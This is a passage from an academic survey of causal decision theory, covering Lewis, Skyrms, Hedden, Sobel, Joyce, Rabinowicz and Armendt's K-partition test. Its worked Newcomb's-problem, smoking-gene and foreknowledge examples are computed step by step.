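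Skyrms and Lewis must therefore agree about an agent's decision if their partitions both fix the chances of the outcomes she cares about, her credences match those chances, and one partition refines the other. If neither refines the other, she can form a third partition by intersecting the cells of one with the cells of the other. If this partition meets the same conditions, it gives the same values as each of the original two, so those two agree.

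The agreement could fail if "smoking causes cancer" isn't a factor in Skyrms's sense. His cells may then not fix the chance of cancer, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

Foreknowledge is a harder problem because it makes the agent's credences differ from the chances. In the same letter, Lewis imagines someone on the eve of a battle. Spending all he has on armour would greatly improve his chances of surviving but leave him a pauper. He has trustworthy news from the future that he will survive, but it doesn't mention whether he bought the armour. If he weights the outcomes by their chances, he should buy it. If he weights them by his credences, survival is certain either way and the armour is a waste of money. Lewis saw excellent reasons on both sides and had no idea which choice was rational. *Decision and foreknowledge*, a later paper by Gallow, argues that a suitable version of causal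 decision theory can handle such cases.

### Hedden's counterfactual theory

If Lewis's cells are lists of counterfactuals, one can ask what makes the theory causal. Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that philosophers have conflated two theories, one that evaluates an act by what it would cause and one that evaluates it by which outcomes would be likely if the agent did it. He defends the counterfactual theory, in the form that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper gave it, and thinks the causal theory goes wrong where causation and counterfactual dependence differ.

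One such case is throwing a rock that would break a window that is going to break anyway. Hedden grants that the existing versions of causal decision theory all advise against throwing it, but says that this advice conflicts with their guiding idea of causing good results. Gallow holds that the guiding idea was always influence. Hedden's complaint fairly applies to some of the founders' slogans, but not to the formulas.

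Hedden's next case does concern the formulas. Someone has an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or stay at home. She cares only about whether she walks and whether she gets cake or jello, and dinner is already made. Walking doesn't cause her to walk, so Hedden suggests that a causal theory would ignore the pleasure of walking. Lewis's cells describe whatever doesn't depend causally on her act, so he also suggests that they might have to include the act itself.

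Gallow answers with a calculation. Give walking and cake together a value of 4, either one alone a value of 2, and staying in with jello a value of 0. If she thinks cake and jello equally likely, then

U(walk) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3

U(stay) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

and she should walk. The formula counts the walk because it uses V(A and K), the value of the act and the cell together. Nor does either definition of the cells put the act inside them. Skyrms's cells contain only what is outside the agent's influence, and her own choice isn't. Lewis's contain only claims about how things depend on her choice. Hedden's description mixes the two definitions, and Gallow's reply here seems decisive.

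Hedden's remaining case is a pair of bets on whether the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together entail that the agent will take the first bet. She can't influence either, so he concludes that a causal theorist must use "entailed" and "not entailed" as cells. The second bet has the higher listed payoff in both cells, yet anyone who takes it can expect to lose. Gallow objects that "entailed" can't be one of Lewis's cells, because it is incompatible with taking the second bet, and Lewis required every cell to be compatible with every act. More importantly, Lewis's theory and Hedden's use the same conditionals here, so if those conditionals lead to bad recommendations, they do so in both theories.

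Hedden and Gallow disagree less about the theory than the titles of their papers suggest. Hedden says of Joyce's version that "my only objection is terminological". He also suggests, as one option if some acts would have no definite outcome, using cells that describe everything counterfactually independent of the choice. Gallow shows that these cells refine Lewis's, so the agreement proof applies to them under the same conditions. Hedden does reject Lewis's middle position, on which outcomes can be indefinite while their chances are definite. Someone who agrees with him has a reason to prefer Sobel's and Joyce's approach, as many causal theorists already do.

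The theories could still give different advice if ordinary counterfactuals backtrack in some decisions and causal ones don't. Gallow allows this, but Hedden doesn't argue that ordinary counterfactuals backtrack in his betting case. If ordinary counterfactuals backtracked in Newcomb's problem, a theory that relied on them would recommend taking one box.

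## Sobel and Joyce: no special partition

Howard Sobel and James Joyce build an agent's causal beliefs into her credences, not into her list of states. To evaluate an act, she revises her credences to reflect what would happen if she did it, then averages the values of the possible worlds, weighted by those revised credences. She can group the worlds into any states she likes, because the grouping doesn't change the average.

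### Imaging, one world at a time

They revise probabilities by imaging, which Lewis introduced in 1976. For each world, the agent asks what would have happened there if she had done the act. She then moves that world's probability to the world or worlds that would have resulted.

Four worlds are enough to model Newcomb's problem, because the agent takes one box or two and the closed box is full or empty. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two.

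| World | Credence | Conditional on one box | Imaged on one box | Imaged on two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One box, empty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

To image on taking one box, she keeps the probabilities of the one-box worlds and moves those of the two-box worlds. In "two boxes, full", the million would still have been there if she had taken only the closed box, so she moves that world's 0.05 to "one box, full". In "two boxes, empty", the closed box would still have been empty, so she moves that world's 0.45 to "one box, empty". Each one-box world ends up with 0.5.

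If she instead conditioned on taking one box, she would discard the two-box worlds and scale up the others in proportion, which would raise her credence in a full box from 0.5 to 0.9. Imaging leaves that credence at 0.5, because taking one box doesn't put money in the box.

Sometimes she has to divide a world's probability. Suppose that in one world she declines a bet on a fair coin that nobody will toss unless she bets. When she images on betting, she moves half of that world's probability to a world where she bets and the coin lands heads, and half to one where she bets and it lands tails. She doesn't need a fact about how the coin would have landed, so she avoids the trouble that Gibbard and Harper's formula has with chancy bets.

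In general, let I(v, A, w) be the share of world v's probability that goes to world w when she images on act A. The shares from each world must add up to 1, and they can go only to worlds in which she does A. Her imaged credence in w is

Pᴬ(w) = Σᵥ P(v) × I(v, A, w)

and the value of the act, summing over all worlds w, is

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(w) × V(w)

With the credences in the table, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking two is worth 501,000.

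Because the shares must add up to 1, imaging counts all the probability of the worlds in which the agent does something else. Sobel, however, often defined an act's value with a special conditional, which counts a world that isn't actual only if it would come about as a causal consequence of the act. Schwarz (2021), in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, objects that much of what happens in any world, such as its entire past, is not a consequence of what the agent does now. Taken strictly, the definition would ignore every world in which she does something else. Someone 90% sure she will take 50 cents instead of a dollar would value the 50 cents at 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 and the dollar at 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Schwarz doubts that Sobel meant this.

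### Why the grouping makes no difference

Imaged credences obey the probability calculus, so the regrouping that works for Jeffrey's formula works here too. For a world w in state S, Pᴬ(w) = Pᴬ(S) × Pᴬ(w/S). If we substitute this into the formula for U(A) and collect the worlds in each state, we get

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(S) × Vᴬ(S)

where Vᴬ(S) = Σ Pᴬ(w/S) × V(w). This is the form that Joyce used in his 1999 book. The derivation assumes nothing about the states except that they form a partition.

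Both terms in the formula use imaged credences. Joyce points out that causal theories, as usually formulated, are not partition-invariant. They weight the states causally but value each one with the ordinary V(A and S), which includes whatever evidence the act provides.

The smoker who thinks a gene causes both smoking and cancer illustrates the difference. Suppose her credence in having the gene is 0.5, and she chooses "I enjoy a cigarette" and "I don't" as her states. Smoking would give her a 0.95 chance of enjoyment, so that is the first state's causal weight if she smokes. But V(smoke and enjoy) is −738, which still reflects her 0.74 credence in cancer given that she smokes. Smoking is therefore worth −738.1 and refraining −259.9, the same as their news values. With imaged credences, cancer has a probability of 0.5 whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth −498.1 and refraining −499.9,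 as with Skyrms's cells.

### Right and wrong predictions as states

In Newcomb's problem, Savage's formula favours one box if the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". The partition-invariant formula doesn't. As before, let p be the agent's credence that the closed box is full. If she took one box, the prediction would be right if and only if the box is full, so "right" has an imaged probability of p. If she took both, it would be right if and only if the box is empty, so "right" has a probability of 1 − p. Therefore

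U(one box) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p

U(two boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,000 + p × 1,001,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

and taking both boxes is better by 1,000, just as it is when the states are "full" and "empty".

Some of these weights look odd. An agent who is almost certain that she will take both boxes has a p of about 0.1. Supposing that she takes only one, she must then give "the prediction is right" a probability of about 0.1, although she considers the predictor 90% accurate. Causal theorists accept this because she thinks the predictor has probably foreseen that she will take both, so taking one would probably make the prediction wrong.

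### Where the causal beliefs went

The agent no longer has to find the right states, but she does have to know where each world's probability should go. If she held the predictor's accuracy fixed instead of the contents of the box, she would move the probability of "two boxes, empty" to "one box, full", and that of "two boxes, full" to "one box, empty". The same formula would then give one box a value of 900,000 and two boxes a value of 101,000, as Jeffrey's does. Partition invariance therefore can't settle whether she should take one box or two.

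Joyce draws a similar lesson. He treats conditioning and imaging as two ways of supposing that an act is done, and he uses one equation for both, which gives evidential decision theory with conditioning and causal decision theory with imaging. He writes that "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective", and that the two sides disagree only about which perspective an agent should take when she evaluates acts. He also holds that she can't reduce her causal beliefs to conditional credences in propositions with no causal content.

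To some extent, such formulas do bring in a privileged partition. We can partition the worlds by putting two in the same cell if, whichever act the agent supposed, their probability would go to the same worlds in the same shares. Sobel called these shares tendencies, and Rabinowicz reports that Lewis proposed to identify the cells with his own dependency hypotheses. Gallow proves that the sum over worlds equals Lewis's sum over cells if the shares equal the chances and the agent's credences match those chances. Under these conditions, no probability leaves a cell K, so Pᴬ(K) equals P(K), and within K the imaged credences equal her credences conditional on A and K.

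Joyce's theory spares the agent from listing those cells. The smoker can think about enjoyment and cancer, as people do, provided she can judge how likely each would be if she smoked and how good her life would then be. She may have little basis for these judgments. Gallow explains that in cases like that of the extra child who might become a dentist, Joyce requires only that an outcome's imaged probability be at least its expected chance, and at most 1 minus the expected chance that it doesn't happen. If the agent is sure that neither chance is definite, any number from 0 to 1 meets this requirement.

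### Sobel's partition theorems

Sobel proved two partition theorems in 1989 and returned to them in *Analyses Of Expected Utilities in A Causal Decision Theory* (1991). A restricted theorem covers only certain partitions and uses the utility of the act in conjunction with each state:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A and S)

An unrestricted theorem holds for every partition and uses the utility of the act conditional on each state:

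U(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A given S)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from Paul Weirich to explain why "given" differs from "and". Someone considers what would happen if she bet that Jefferson City is the capital of Missouri, given that the capital is St. Louis. She supposes the bet as something she might do, and considers its effects. She supposes that St. Louis is the capital as something that might turn out to be true, and considers the evidence. If she supposed both together as a conjunction, she would have to treat them in the same way.

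She calculates U(A given S) by conditioning on S and then imaging on A. Each world v contributes P(v) times the value that A would have there, and grouping these contributions by the state that is true in v gives the unrestricted theorem. Joyce's formula groups the probability by the state in which it ends up, while Sobel's groups it by the state in which it starts.

The states "right" and "wrong" make a good test because their weights are the same unconditional 0.9 and 0.1 that favoured one box in Savage's formula. If the prediction is right, the agent is in one of two worlds from the table above, "one box, full" or "two boxes, empty", with equal probability. The closed box is then as likely to be full as empty, so taking one box would bring her 500,000 on average and taking both would bring her 501,000. The figures are the same if the prediction is wrong, so taking both is still better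 by 1,000 after weighting.

The restricted theorem is more useful for calculation, and Sobel gives Newcomb's problem as an application. If the states are "full" and "empty", the agent needs only p and the four payoffs. These states work for the same reasons as Skyrms's cells, while "right" and "wrong" fail because they depend causally on the act.

The unrestricted theorem does little to simplify calculations. To find the utility of taking one box given a right prediction, we still had to consider the contents of the box. For a single state that is certain to be true, the theorem reduces to U(A) = U(A). Sobel considered it important for theory because it guarantees partition invariance.

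### A hunch about a coin

Rabinowicz shows that Lewis's formula is also an imaging formula. Lewis spreads a world's probability over the worlds where the agent does A and the same dependency hypothesis K holds, in proportion to her credences conditional on A and K, while Sobel spreads it in proportion to the chances. The two methods differ only if the agent thinks she has some insight into how a chance process will turn out.

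Suppose she can pay 60 dollars for a bet that returns 100 dollars if a coin lands heads, and nobody will toss the coin unless she bets. She is sure the chance of heads is 1/2, but she has a hunch that the coin will land heads, and her credence in heads if she bets is 0.8. With Sobel's shares, the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10, so she should decline. With Lewis's, it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 60 = 20, so she should accept.

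Rabinowicz first presented such cases as a conflict between the two theories. He withdrew that claim in his reply to Lewis's letter of 1982, because Lewis had deliberately excluded these cases from his theory. Lewis excluded them because he was unsure what such an agent should do, not because he thought hunches were irrational. He thought that precognition was logically possible and that good evidence could convince a perfectly rational agent that she had news from the future.

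Sobel's formula does yield a recommendation, but only because it gives the hunch no weight. That seems reasonable when the hunch is a vague feeling about a coin, but much less reasonable when it comes from a source that has correctly predicted thousands of tosses.

### Centered chances

Rabinowicz suggests replacing ordinary chances with "centered chances", an idea that Sobel had tentatively suggested in 1978 and viewed more favorably by 1982. Roughly, the centered chance of an outcome given an act is its chance once everything that doesn't depend on the act has happened. If the agent bets and the coin lands heads, the centered chance of heads given the bet is 1, but if she declines and the coin isn't tossed, it is still 1/2.

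Sobel's own definition used the ordinary chance whenever the agent doesn't do the act. Rabinowicz rejects this because a coin might be tossed whether or not she bets. If it lands heads, the centered chance of heads is 1 even if she declined to bet. He also describes a bet that two coins will match, where the first has a 1/2 chance of landing heads and the second has a 1/3 chance. The first coin will be tossed whatever she does, but the second will be tossed only if she bets. Her ordinary chance of winning is 1/2. If she declines and the first coin lands heads, her centered chance of having won is 1/3, the chance that the second would have landed heads too.

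To apply this to the hunch, let c be her credence that she will bet. In the worlds where she bets, her credence in heads is 0.8, and in the others the centered chance of heads is 1/2. The bet is therefore worth

100 × (0.8c + 0.5(1 − c)) − 60 = 30c − 10

and she should accept if c is more than 1/3. Whether the bet is a good idea depends on how likely she thinks she is to make it.

Lewis's example of the man who knows he will survive a battle works in the same way. In his letter, Rabinowicz gives survival a value of 100 and the poverty that comes with buying armour a value of −10. He sets the chance of survival at 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without it. With ordinary chances, buying is worth 56.7 and not buying 33.3. With credences, survival is certain, so buying is worth 90 and not buying 100. With centered chances, the man should buy the armour if his credence that he will is above 13/30. If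 he doesn't expect to buy it, he can infer that he will survive without it.

Rabinowicz found it strange that the rationality of an act could depend on its credence, and centered chances have other problems. By this standard, an agent who bets and loses did the wrong thing, although betting would have been right if she hadn't bet. He also tried to define the centered chance as the limit of the ordinary chance over time, but he admits that he has no answer to one counterexample: an endless series of tosses might never produce heads, although the chance that it will at some point remains 1 throughout. For agents without foreknowledge, he expects the averages of centered and ordinary chances to coincide, so the proposal would rarely change anyone's decision.

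### Whether predicted acts are cases of foreknowledge

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, holds that Newcomb's problem is a case of foreknowledge. If so, these difficulties would affect every decision with a predictor. Lewis allowed an agent's credences to depart from the known chances if she had "inadmissible" evidence, such as a glimpse in a crystal ball. Price treats Newcomb problems as special cases in which the inadmissible information is conditional on the act. He recommends taking one box in the most supernatural versions and two boxes in more realistic ones.

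Both kinds of evidence can make a choice correlate with things it doesn't affect. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern discusses how "exotic evidence", which is about things causally downstream of a choice, can do this. For example, if a man knows that he will survive a battle, going without armour is evidence that the enemy is weak.

In Newcomb's problem, however, once the agent supposes that the box is empty, taking one box gives her no reason to think it is full, so her act provides no evidence about the contents within any of Lewis's cells. With the hunch, she can suppose that the chance of heads is exactly 1/2 and still expect heads. Because the evidence remains within the cell, Lewis's and Sobel's formulas give different results. They give the same result in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, whatever the predictor's method, provided her choice does not influence the prediction.

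The hunch does matter for a predicted act if the agent leaves her choice to a chance process that the predictor has foreseen. In Gibbard and Harper's story of Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two cities, and Death, who is good at predicting him, is already waiting in one of them. Suppose the man can decide by tossing a fair coin, and Death foresees such tosses with 90% accuracy. Wherever Death is, the coin has a 1/2 chance of sending the man to the other city, so Sobel's formula with ordinary chances gives him a 1/2 chance of escape. Lewis's formula instead uses the man's credence that he will escape given the toss and Death's location, which is only 0.1.

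Certainty creates a more common problem. Lewis's formula uses V(A and K), which is undefined if the agent's credence in A and K is 0, so Lewis assumed that she is never absolutely certain that such a conjunction is false. An agent who is certain that the predictor is right violates this assumption, because she gives no credence to taking one box and finding it empty. Imaging still works, because it can move probability from "two boxes, empty" to "one box, empty".

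In *The faulty signal problem*, Listwa (2018) argues that Lewis's formula gives no recommendation in a wider class of decisions than Rabinowicz had recognised, and concludes that a genuinely causal theory needs imaging. Lewis could fill the gaps by calculating the value of A and K from the chances that K specifies, without using the agent's conditional credences, but he would then be using Sobel's formula.

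## Armendt's test from preferences

An agent who uses Sobel's formulas needs credences and causal beliefs that determine how to image them. Brad Armendt starts from her preferences instead. He began this work in his dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), and published it in the 1986 article that contains the smoking example. Armendt supplies a representation theorem and a test for K-partitions to answer Eells's objections. The test lets an agent check whether a partition is suitable by comparing how she ranks an act under different hypotheses.

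### Preferring one thing given another

A conditional preference is a preference for one proposition under the hypothesis that another is true. For instance, Armendt ranks swimming this afternoon lower under the hypothesis that it rains, but the hypothesis that it is snowing in Tibet makes no difference. He has these preferences now, and they need not match what he would want if it did rain, or if he came to believe that it would.

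As in Sobel's unrestricted theorem, "given" differs from "and". If it didn't, A given B would always be as good as B given A. But having medical insurance, given that one is seriously ill in hospital, is much better than being seriously ill in hospital, given that one has insurance.

It also does not mean "if B, then A". Armendt borrows an example from Lewis in which a die pays 2 dollars for a six, 1 dollar for a five and nothing otherwise. Given that the die shows three or more, "two or six" is better than "one, five or six", because it guarantees 2 dollars while the other leaves an average of 1.50. The order is reversed for the two conditionals, if each is read as true whenever the die shows less than three. "If three or more, then two or six" is true for a one, a two or a six, with an average payoff of 0.67. "If three or more, then one, five or six" is also true for a five, which raises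 the average to 0.75.

Armendt assumes that an agent can compare any two conditional preferences, even under different hypotheses, such as swimming given rain and reading given sunshine. Peter Fishburn, the decision theorist whose axioms he uses, makes the same assumption but acknowledges that such comparisons may raise conceptual difficulties.

### The value of an act given itself

For Armendt, it makes sense to ask how good A is given A, because he doesn't treat a hypothesis as news already received. The question would be pointless if preferences were only preferences for news, since someone who has supposed that she will take both boxes can't learn anything by hearing that she will. Armendt thinks one can even want something on the hypothesis that it is false, as he might want Pegasus to be alive on the hypothesis that Pegasus never lived.

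The hypothesis that an agent does A can change how good A looks to her, because it may be evidence about the circumstances she would be acting in. An example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time and an agent who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two.

| | No hypothesis | Given that she takes one box | Given that she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that the closed box is full | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
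| Value of taking one box | 500,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Value of taking both boxes | 501,000 | 901,000 | 101,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth 501,000 unconditionally, 101,000 given that she takes both, and 901,000 given that she takes one. In every column, this is 1,000 more than taking one box is worth. Jeffrey's news values come from different columns of the table: 900,000 for taking one box given that she takes one, and 101,000 for taking both given that she takes both. Evidential decision theory evaluates each act on the hypothesis that she performs it, while causal decision theory evaluates both acts on the same hypothesis.

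The smoking example has the same structure. If the smoker's credence that she will smoke is 0.5, the cigarette is worth −498.1 unconditionally, −738.1 given that she smokes and −258.1 given that she refrains. In Death in Damascus, going to Aleppo is better given that the man stays in Damascus, and staying is better given that he goes to Aleppo.

For many propositions the hypothesis makes no difference. Armendt thinks a candidate's winning an election is probably as good given that she wins as it is unconditionally. He says the same about his swim, with some hesitation, because someone might take his swimming as a sign that conditions are good. Swimming would then be better given that he swims, and he thinks K-expectation should be used for ordinary swimming too in that case.

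The unconditional values depend on how likely the agent thinks each act is. If q is her credence that she will take one box, taking both boxes is worth 101,000 + 800,000q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Isaac Levi objects to any decision theory in which a deliberating agent has credences about her own acts. Joyce replied that an agent may have such credences, but that causal decision theory need not require them. Armendt's version requires them because his theorem assigns a probability to every proposition in the agent's ranking, including those that describe her acts.

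### Fishburn's axioms

Fishburn published the theorem in 1973. Armendt reinterprets it so that the agent's preferences are for propositions, as in Jeffrey's theory, and states it with eleven axioms.

The first four describe what she has preferences about. She ranks lotteries as well as propositions. Armendt imagines a powerful genie running these lotteries, with pieces of news as prizes. One lottery might give a 0.6 chance of the news that it will rain tomorrow and a 0.4 chance of the news that it won't. A prize can also be a ticket to another lottery. She has a ranking of this kind under each hypothesis, and all these rankings fit into a single order. But a lottery can't mix prizes under different hypotheses, such as swimming given rain and reading given sunshine.

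Two more axioms let us measure how strong the agent's preferences are. The first, continuity, requires that if z lies between x and y in her ranking, some lottery on x and y is exactly as good as z. The second requires that if x is as good as z, and y is as good as w, then an even chance of x or y is as good as an even chance of z or w. By a theorem of Herstein and Milnor, the agent then has a utility scale under each hypothesis. The scales for different hypotheses still have to be aligned.

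An averaging axiom relates her preferences under different hypotheses. If swimming on a sunny holiday is at least as good as swimming on a cloudy one, then swimming on a holiday that may be either must rank between the two, or level with one of them. Another axiom ensures that if she has a preference about swimming under each of these hypotheses, she also has one under "sunny or cloudy". A further axiom requires only that she is not indifferent between everything.

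The last two are structural axioms, which require her ranking to contain enough items for the measurement to work. For any two incompatible hypotheses A and B, there must be something she likes better given A than given B, and something else she likes better given B than given A. Some lottery on these two items is then equally good under both hypotheses, and Fishburn uses it to combine the separate scales.

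Under the other structural axiom, if some item is equally good given two of three incompatible hypotheses, there must be an item that is equally good given exactly two of the three. Armendt imagines meeting a friend for lunch at whichever of restaurants a, b and c the friend picks. Even if lunch would be equally good at all three, he can consider "meet my friend for lunch and pay his bill the next time we eat at c". This may be equally good given that the friend picks a and given that he picks b, but not given that he picks c.

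### What the theorem delivers

If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there are utilities and probabilities that obey an averaging rule. For incompatible hypotheses A and B, and any item x,

U(x given (A or B)) = P(A/A or B) × U(x given A) + P(B/A or B) × U(x given B)

Suppose that swimming has a utility of 10 on a sunny holiday, 2 on a cloudy one and 8 on a holiday that may be either. The weight on "sunny" must be 0.75, because 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. By the theorem, the same weight works for a picnic, a museum visit and everything else the agent ranks, so we can reasonably treat 0.75 as her credence that a holiday will be sunny, given that it will be either sunny or cloudy.

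Only one set of probabilities fits her preferences. Her utilities are unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. Fishburn gives examples in which these results fail without the structural axioms. For example, without the axiom about three hypotheses, the weights may not add up as probabilities should.

The agent can apply the averaging rule repeatedly to divide what she considers possible into any number of states:

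U(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A given S)

This rule holds for every partition. It has the same form as Sobel's unrestricted partition theorem, although Armendt derives it from preferences and Sobel from imaging. Armendt can therefore say what an act is worth without a K-partition, but he needs one to get from this rule to Skyrms's formula, which replaces the value of an act given a state with the values of conjunctions.

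### Deriving K-expectation

Armendt imposes two conditions on the partition into cells K and the partition into consequences C. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Joyce's 1999 book, names them "Value Screening" and "Existence of Consequences":

- Value screening: for every cell K, the agent is indifferent between A given K and A given (A and K).
- Existence of consequences: for every K and C, she is indifferent between A given (A and K and C) and the conjunction "A and K and C" itself.

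Value screening means that once she supposes K, also supposing that she does A makes A look no better or worse. The condition on consequences means that the conjunctions include everything she cares about in doing A. A smoker's list that covers her enjoyment of the cigarette but leaves out cancer fails this condition.

The derivation starts with the averaging rule for the cells:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A given K)

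By value screening, U(A given K) equals U(A given (A and K)), so

U(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A given (A and K))

Now apply the averaging rule again, this time dividing the hypothesis "A and K" by its possible consequences:

U(A given (A and K)) = Σ P(C/A and K) × U(A given (A and K and C))

The condition on consequences lets us replace the last term with U(A and K and C). Putting the pieces together gives

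U(A) = Σⱼ P(Kⱼ) × Σᵢ P(Cᵢ/A and Kⱼ) × U(A and Kⱼ and Cᵢ)

which is Skyrms's K-expectation. The proof assumes that the agent gives each "A and K" some credence, and it skips consequences that are impossible in a given cell.

Armendt also shows that, if the agent gives some credence to not doing A in each cell, value screening is equivalent to A being as good given (A and K) as it is given (not-A and K). This is because the value of A given K is a weighted average of those two values, so if it equals one of them, it must equal the other. This form is often easier to check, since the agent only has to ask whether it matters, within a cell, which act she supposes she will do.

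### Testing the Newcomb partitions

The partition into the states "full" and "empty" passes the test if the consequences are the possible sums of money. Given that the closed box is full, taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000, whether the agent also supposes that she takes both or that she takes one. Given that the box is empty, taking both is worth 1,000 under either supposition. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000 if the closed box is full and 0 if it is empty, again under either supposition. The conjunctions of state and act therefore cover everything she cares about.

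The states "right" and "wrong" fail the test. Given only that the prediction is right, taking both boxes is worth 501,000, which is also the figure from Sobel's unrestricted theorem. But taking both is worth only 1,000 given "right and I take two", because the closed box must then be empty, and 1,001,000 given "right and I take one".

That explains why one-boxing had the higher value in Savage's formula with these states. The payoff table listed 1,000 for taking both boxes when the prediction is right, which is the value given "right and I take two". The formula weighted that value by her credence in "right" alone.

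The smoker's cells also pass the test. Supposing that she has the gene makes smoking look much worse, but also supposing that she smokes makes no further difference. Armendt compares this with the philosopher Wesley Salmon's idea of screening off. One fact screens off a second from a third if, once we know the first, learning the second doesn't change the probability of the third. Here the gene screens off the effect that supposing she smokes would otherwise have on her preference for smoking.

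### Why a partition can fail and still give the right answer

Armendt's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. He points out that a partition might give the correct value by coincidence, even if it meets no sensible condition for being a K-partition.

A simple example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who merely guesses and is right half the time whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent again thinks the two acts equally likely. Taking both boxes is worth 501,000 given either "right" or "wrong", but it is worth 1,000 given "right and I take two" and 1,001,000 given "wrong and I take two". So "right" and "wrong" both fail the test. Yet the K-expectation formula gives the correct value, 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000, because one cell is 500,000 too low, the other is 500,000 too high, and the errors cancel when weighted equally.

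If an agent's partition fails the test, she can therefore conclude only that Armendt's proof doesn't support her result, which may still be right. This makes the test more useful for accepting partitions than for rejecting them. It also doesn't give her a way to find candidates, although Armendt says that suitable partitions are easy to find in the problems that need them.

### When the theory agrees with Jeffrey's

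Armendt wanted his theory to agree with Jeffrey's wherever Jeffrey's gives the right answer. He identifies two sets of conditions under which it does.

Jeffrey's formula applies if an act A is as good given A as it is unconditionally, and the consequences C include everything the agent cares about. U(A) then equals U(A given A), and averaging over consequences gives Jeffrey's formula, Σ P(C/A) × U(A and C). The first condition is value screening applied to a single cell that is certain to be true, such as "I have the gene or I don't". For the smoker, supposing the act changes its value, so this cell fails the condition.

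If studying is connected with passing only because it helps the student pass, supposing that he studies doesn't change the value of studying. He can then safely use Jeffrey's formula to decide whether to study, with "pass" and "fail" as consequences, even though they depend on what he does.

The theories also agree if the states S in some partition are probabilistically independent of the act A, and A given S is as good as "A and S" for every S. This is less helpful when the states are consequences of the act, because acts usually change the probabilities of their consequences.

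A gap between A and A given A therefore means that the agent may need a finer partition than Jeffrey's theory requires, and that she can't rely on the news value. Joyce instead interprets the gap as a sign that she has chosen the wrong states and can't rely on U(A). That isn't quite right because, as he notes himself, U(A) in Fishburn's system is the same for every partition.

### Where causation comes in

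Joyce accepts that a theory of conditional utility is the right place to look for a foundation, but one of his two criticisms of Armendt's theory is that it is hard to see "where causality comes into the picture at all". A K-partition is supposed to describe how things the agent cares about depend on what she does. Armendt's conditions concern only indifference, and Joyce asks how indifference between A given K and A given (A and K) could reflect a causal connection between an act and its consequences.

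We can sharpen the criticism by imagining an agent who holds the predictor's accuracy fixed when she evaluates an act. Given that the prediction is right, she values taking both boxes at 1,000 whether she supposes she will take one box or two. The states "right" and "wrong" pass Armendt's test for her.

"Full" and "empty" fail the test. Given "full and I take two", taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000 to her. Given "full and I take one", the prediction is right, so she thinks taking both would have brought only 1,000. Given "full" alone, her credence that she takes one box is 0.9, so taking both is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000.

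A one-boxer's preferences obey the averaging rule just as a two-boxer's do, but the partition that passes Armendt's test for her preferences favours taking one box. Armendt's conditions identify the states that an agent treats as fixed when she evaluates an act, whether or not her reason for doing so is causal.

Armendt anticipated part of this. He thought that the screening often results from an agent's beliefs about causes, but not that it always must. According to the PhilArchive abstract of his 1988 sequel, "Conditional Preference and Causal Expected Utility", he intends conditional preferences to be sensitive to the agent's causal beliefs. On this interpretation, those beliefs shape her preferences before she applies the test. For example, a two-boxer believes that taking the second box would leave the contents of the first unchanged, so she values taking both boxes, given that she takes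 one, at 901,000.

This is a fair answer to Eells's complaint about subtlety. The agent needs preferences that reflect her causal beliefs, but she doesn't need to define causal relevance or sort states by it.

### Acts that offset any outcome

Joyce's other criticism is of Fishburn's theorem, and he thinks it would undermine the foundation even if Armendt's conditions were perfect. One structural axiom requires that, for any two incompatible hypotheses, there is some act the agent likes better given the first than given the second. Suppose the first is that an asteroid destroys all life on earth in the next five minutes, and the second is that the whole world enjoys peace and prosperity for a thousand years. Joyce thinks no act would be better given the asteroid. He calls acts that could make up for any difference of this kind "mitigators", and holds that a representation theorem should not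 depend on them.

Fishburn conceded in a 1981 review that this axiom "will sometimes fail in realistic situations", but added that the theory needs something like it to do without constant acts, Savage's acts that have the same outcome in every state. Armendt calls the axiom fairly strong and suggests reading such assumptions as conditions on a richer ranking into which a rational person's preferences should fit, so that nobody's actual preferences have to be so extensive. Joyce replies that this doesn't help with mitigators, because a richer ranking would need to contain an item that is better given the asteroid, and a reasonable agent may have no use for any such item.

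Armendt's test is slightly more flexible than Joyce's example suggests, because the item can be any proposition, not only an act, and can even contradict the hypothesis. But the obvious candidates don't work. "The asteroid misses", for instance, is still better given a thousand years of peace. More elaborate candidates might work, but it would be hard to say what anyone's preferences about them are.

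The objection weakens the theorem more than the test. We need only the averaging rule to derive K-expectation from Armendt's two conditions, and Sobel obtains a rule of that form without mitigators. An agent who already has credences and causal beliefs could therefore use Armendt's test to check her partition and ignore Fishburn's axioms. She would lose the guarantee that preferences alone determine her credences and utilities, which was the foundation Eells had asked for.

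### Lotteries and Jeffrey's axioms

The lotteries in the 1986 version are another weakness. The agent must rank a lottery with a 0.25 chance of the news that the White Sox win the pennant and a 0.75 chance of the news that the Cubs do. This differs from giving the Cubs a 0.75 chance of winning, since both teams might win. Armendt thought it would be better to allow only lotteries whose prizes form a partition. His 1988 sequel restricts the lotteries, adds an axiom, and slightly changes the theorem.

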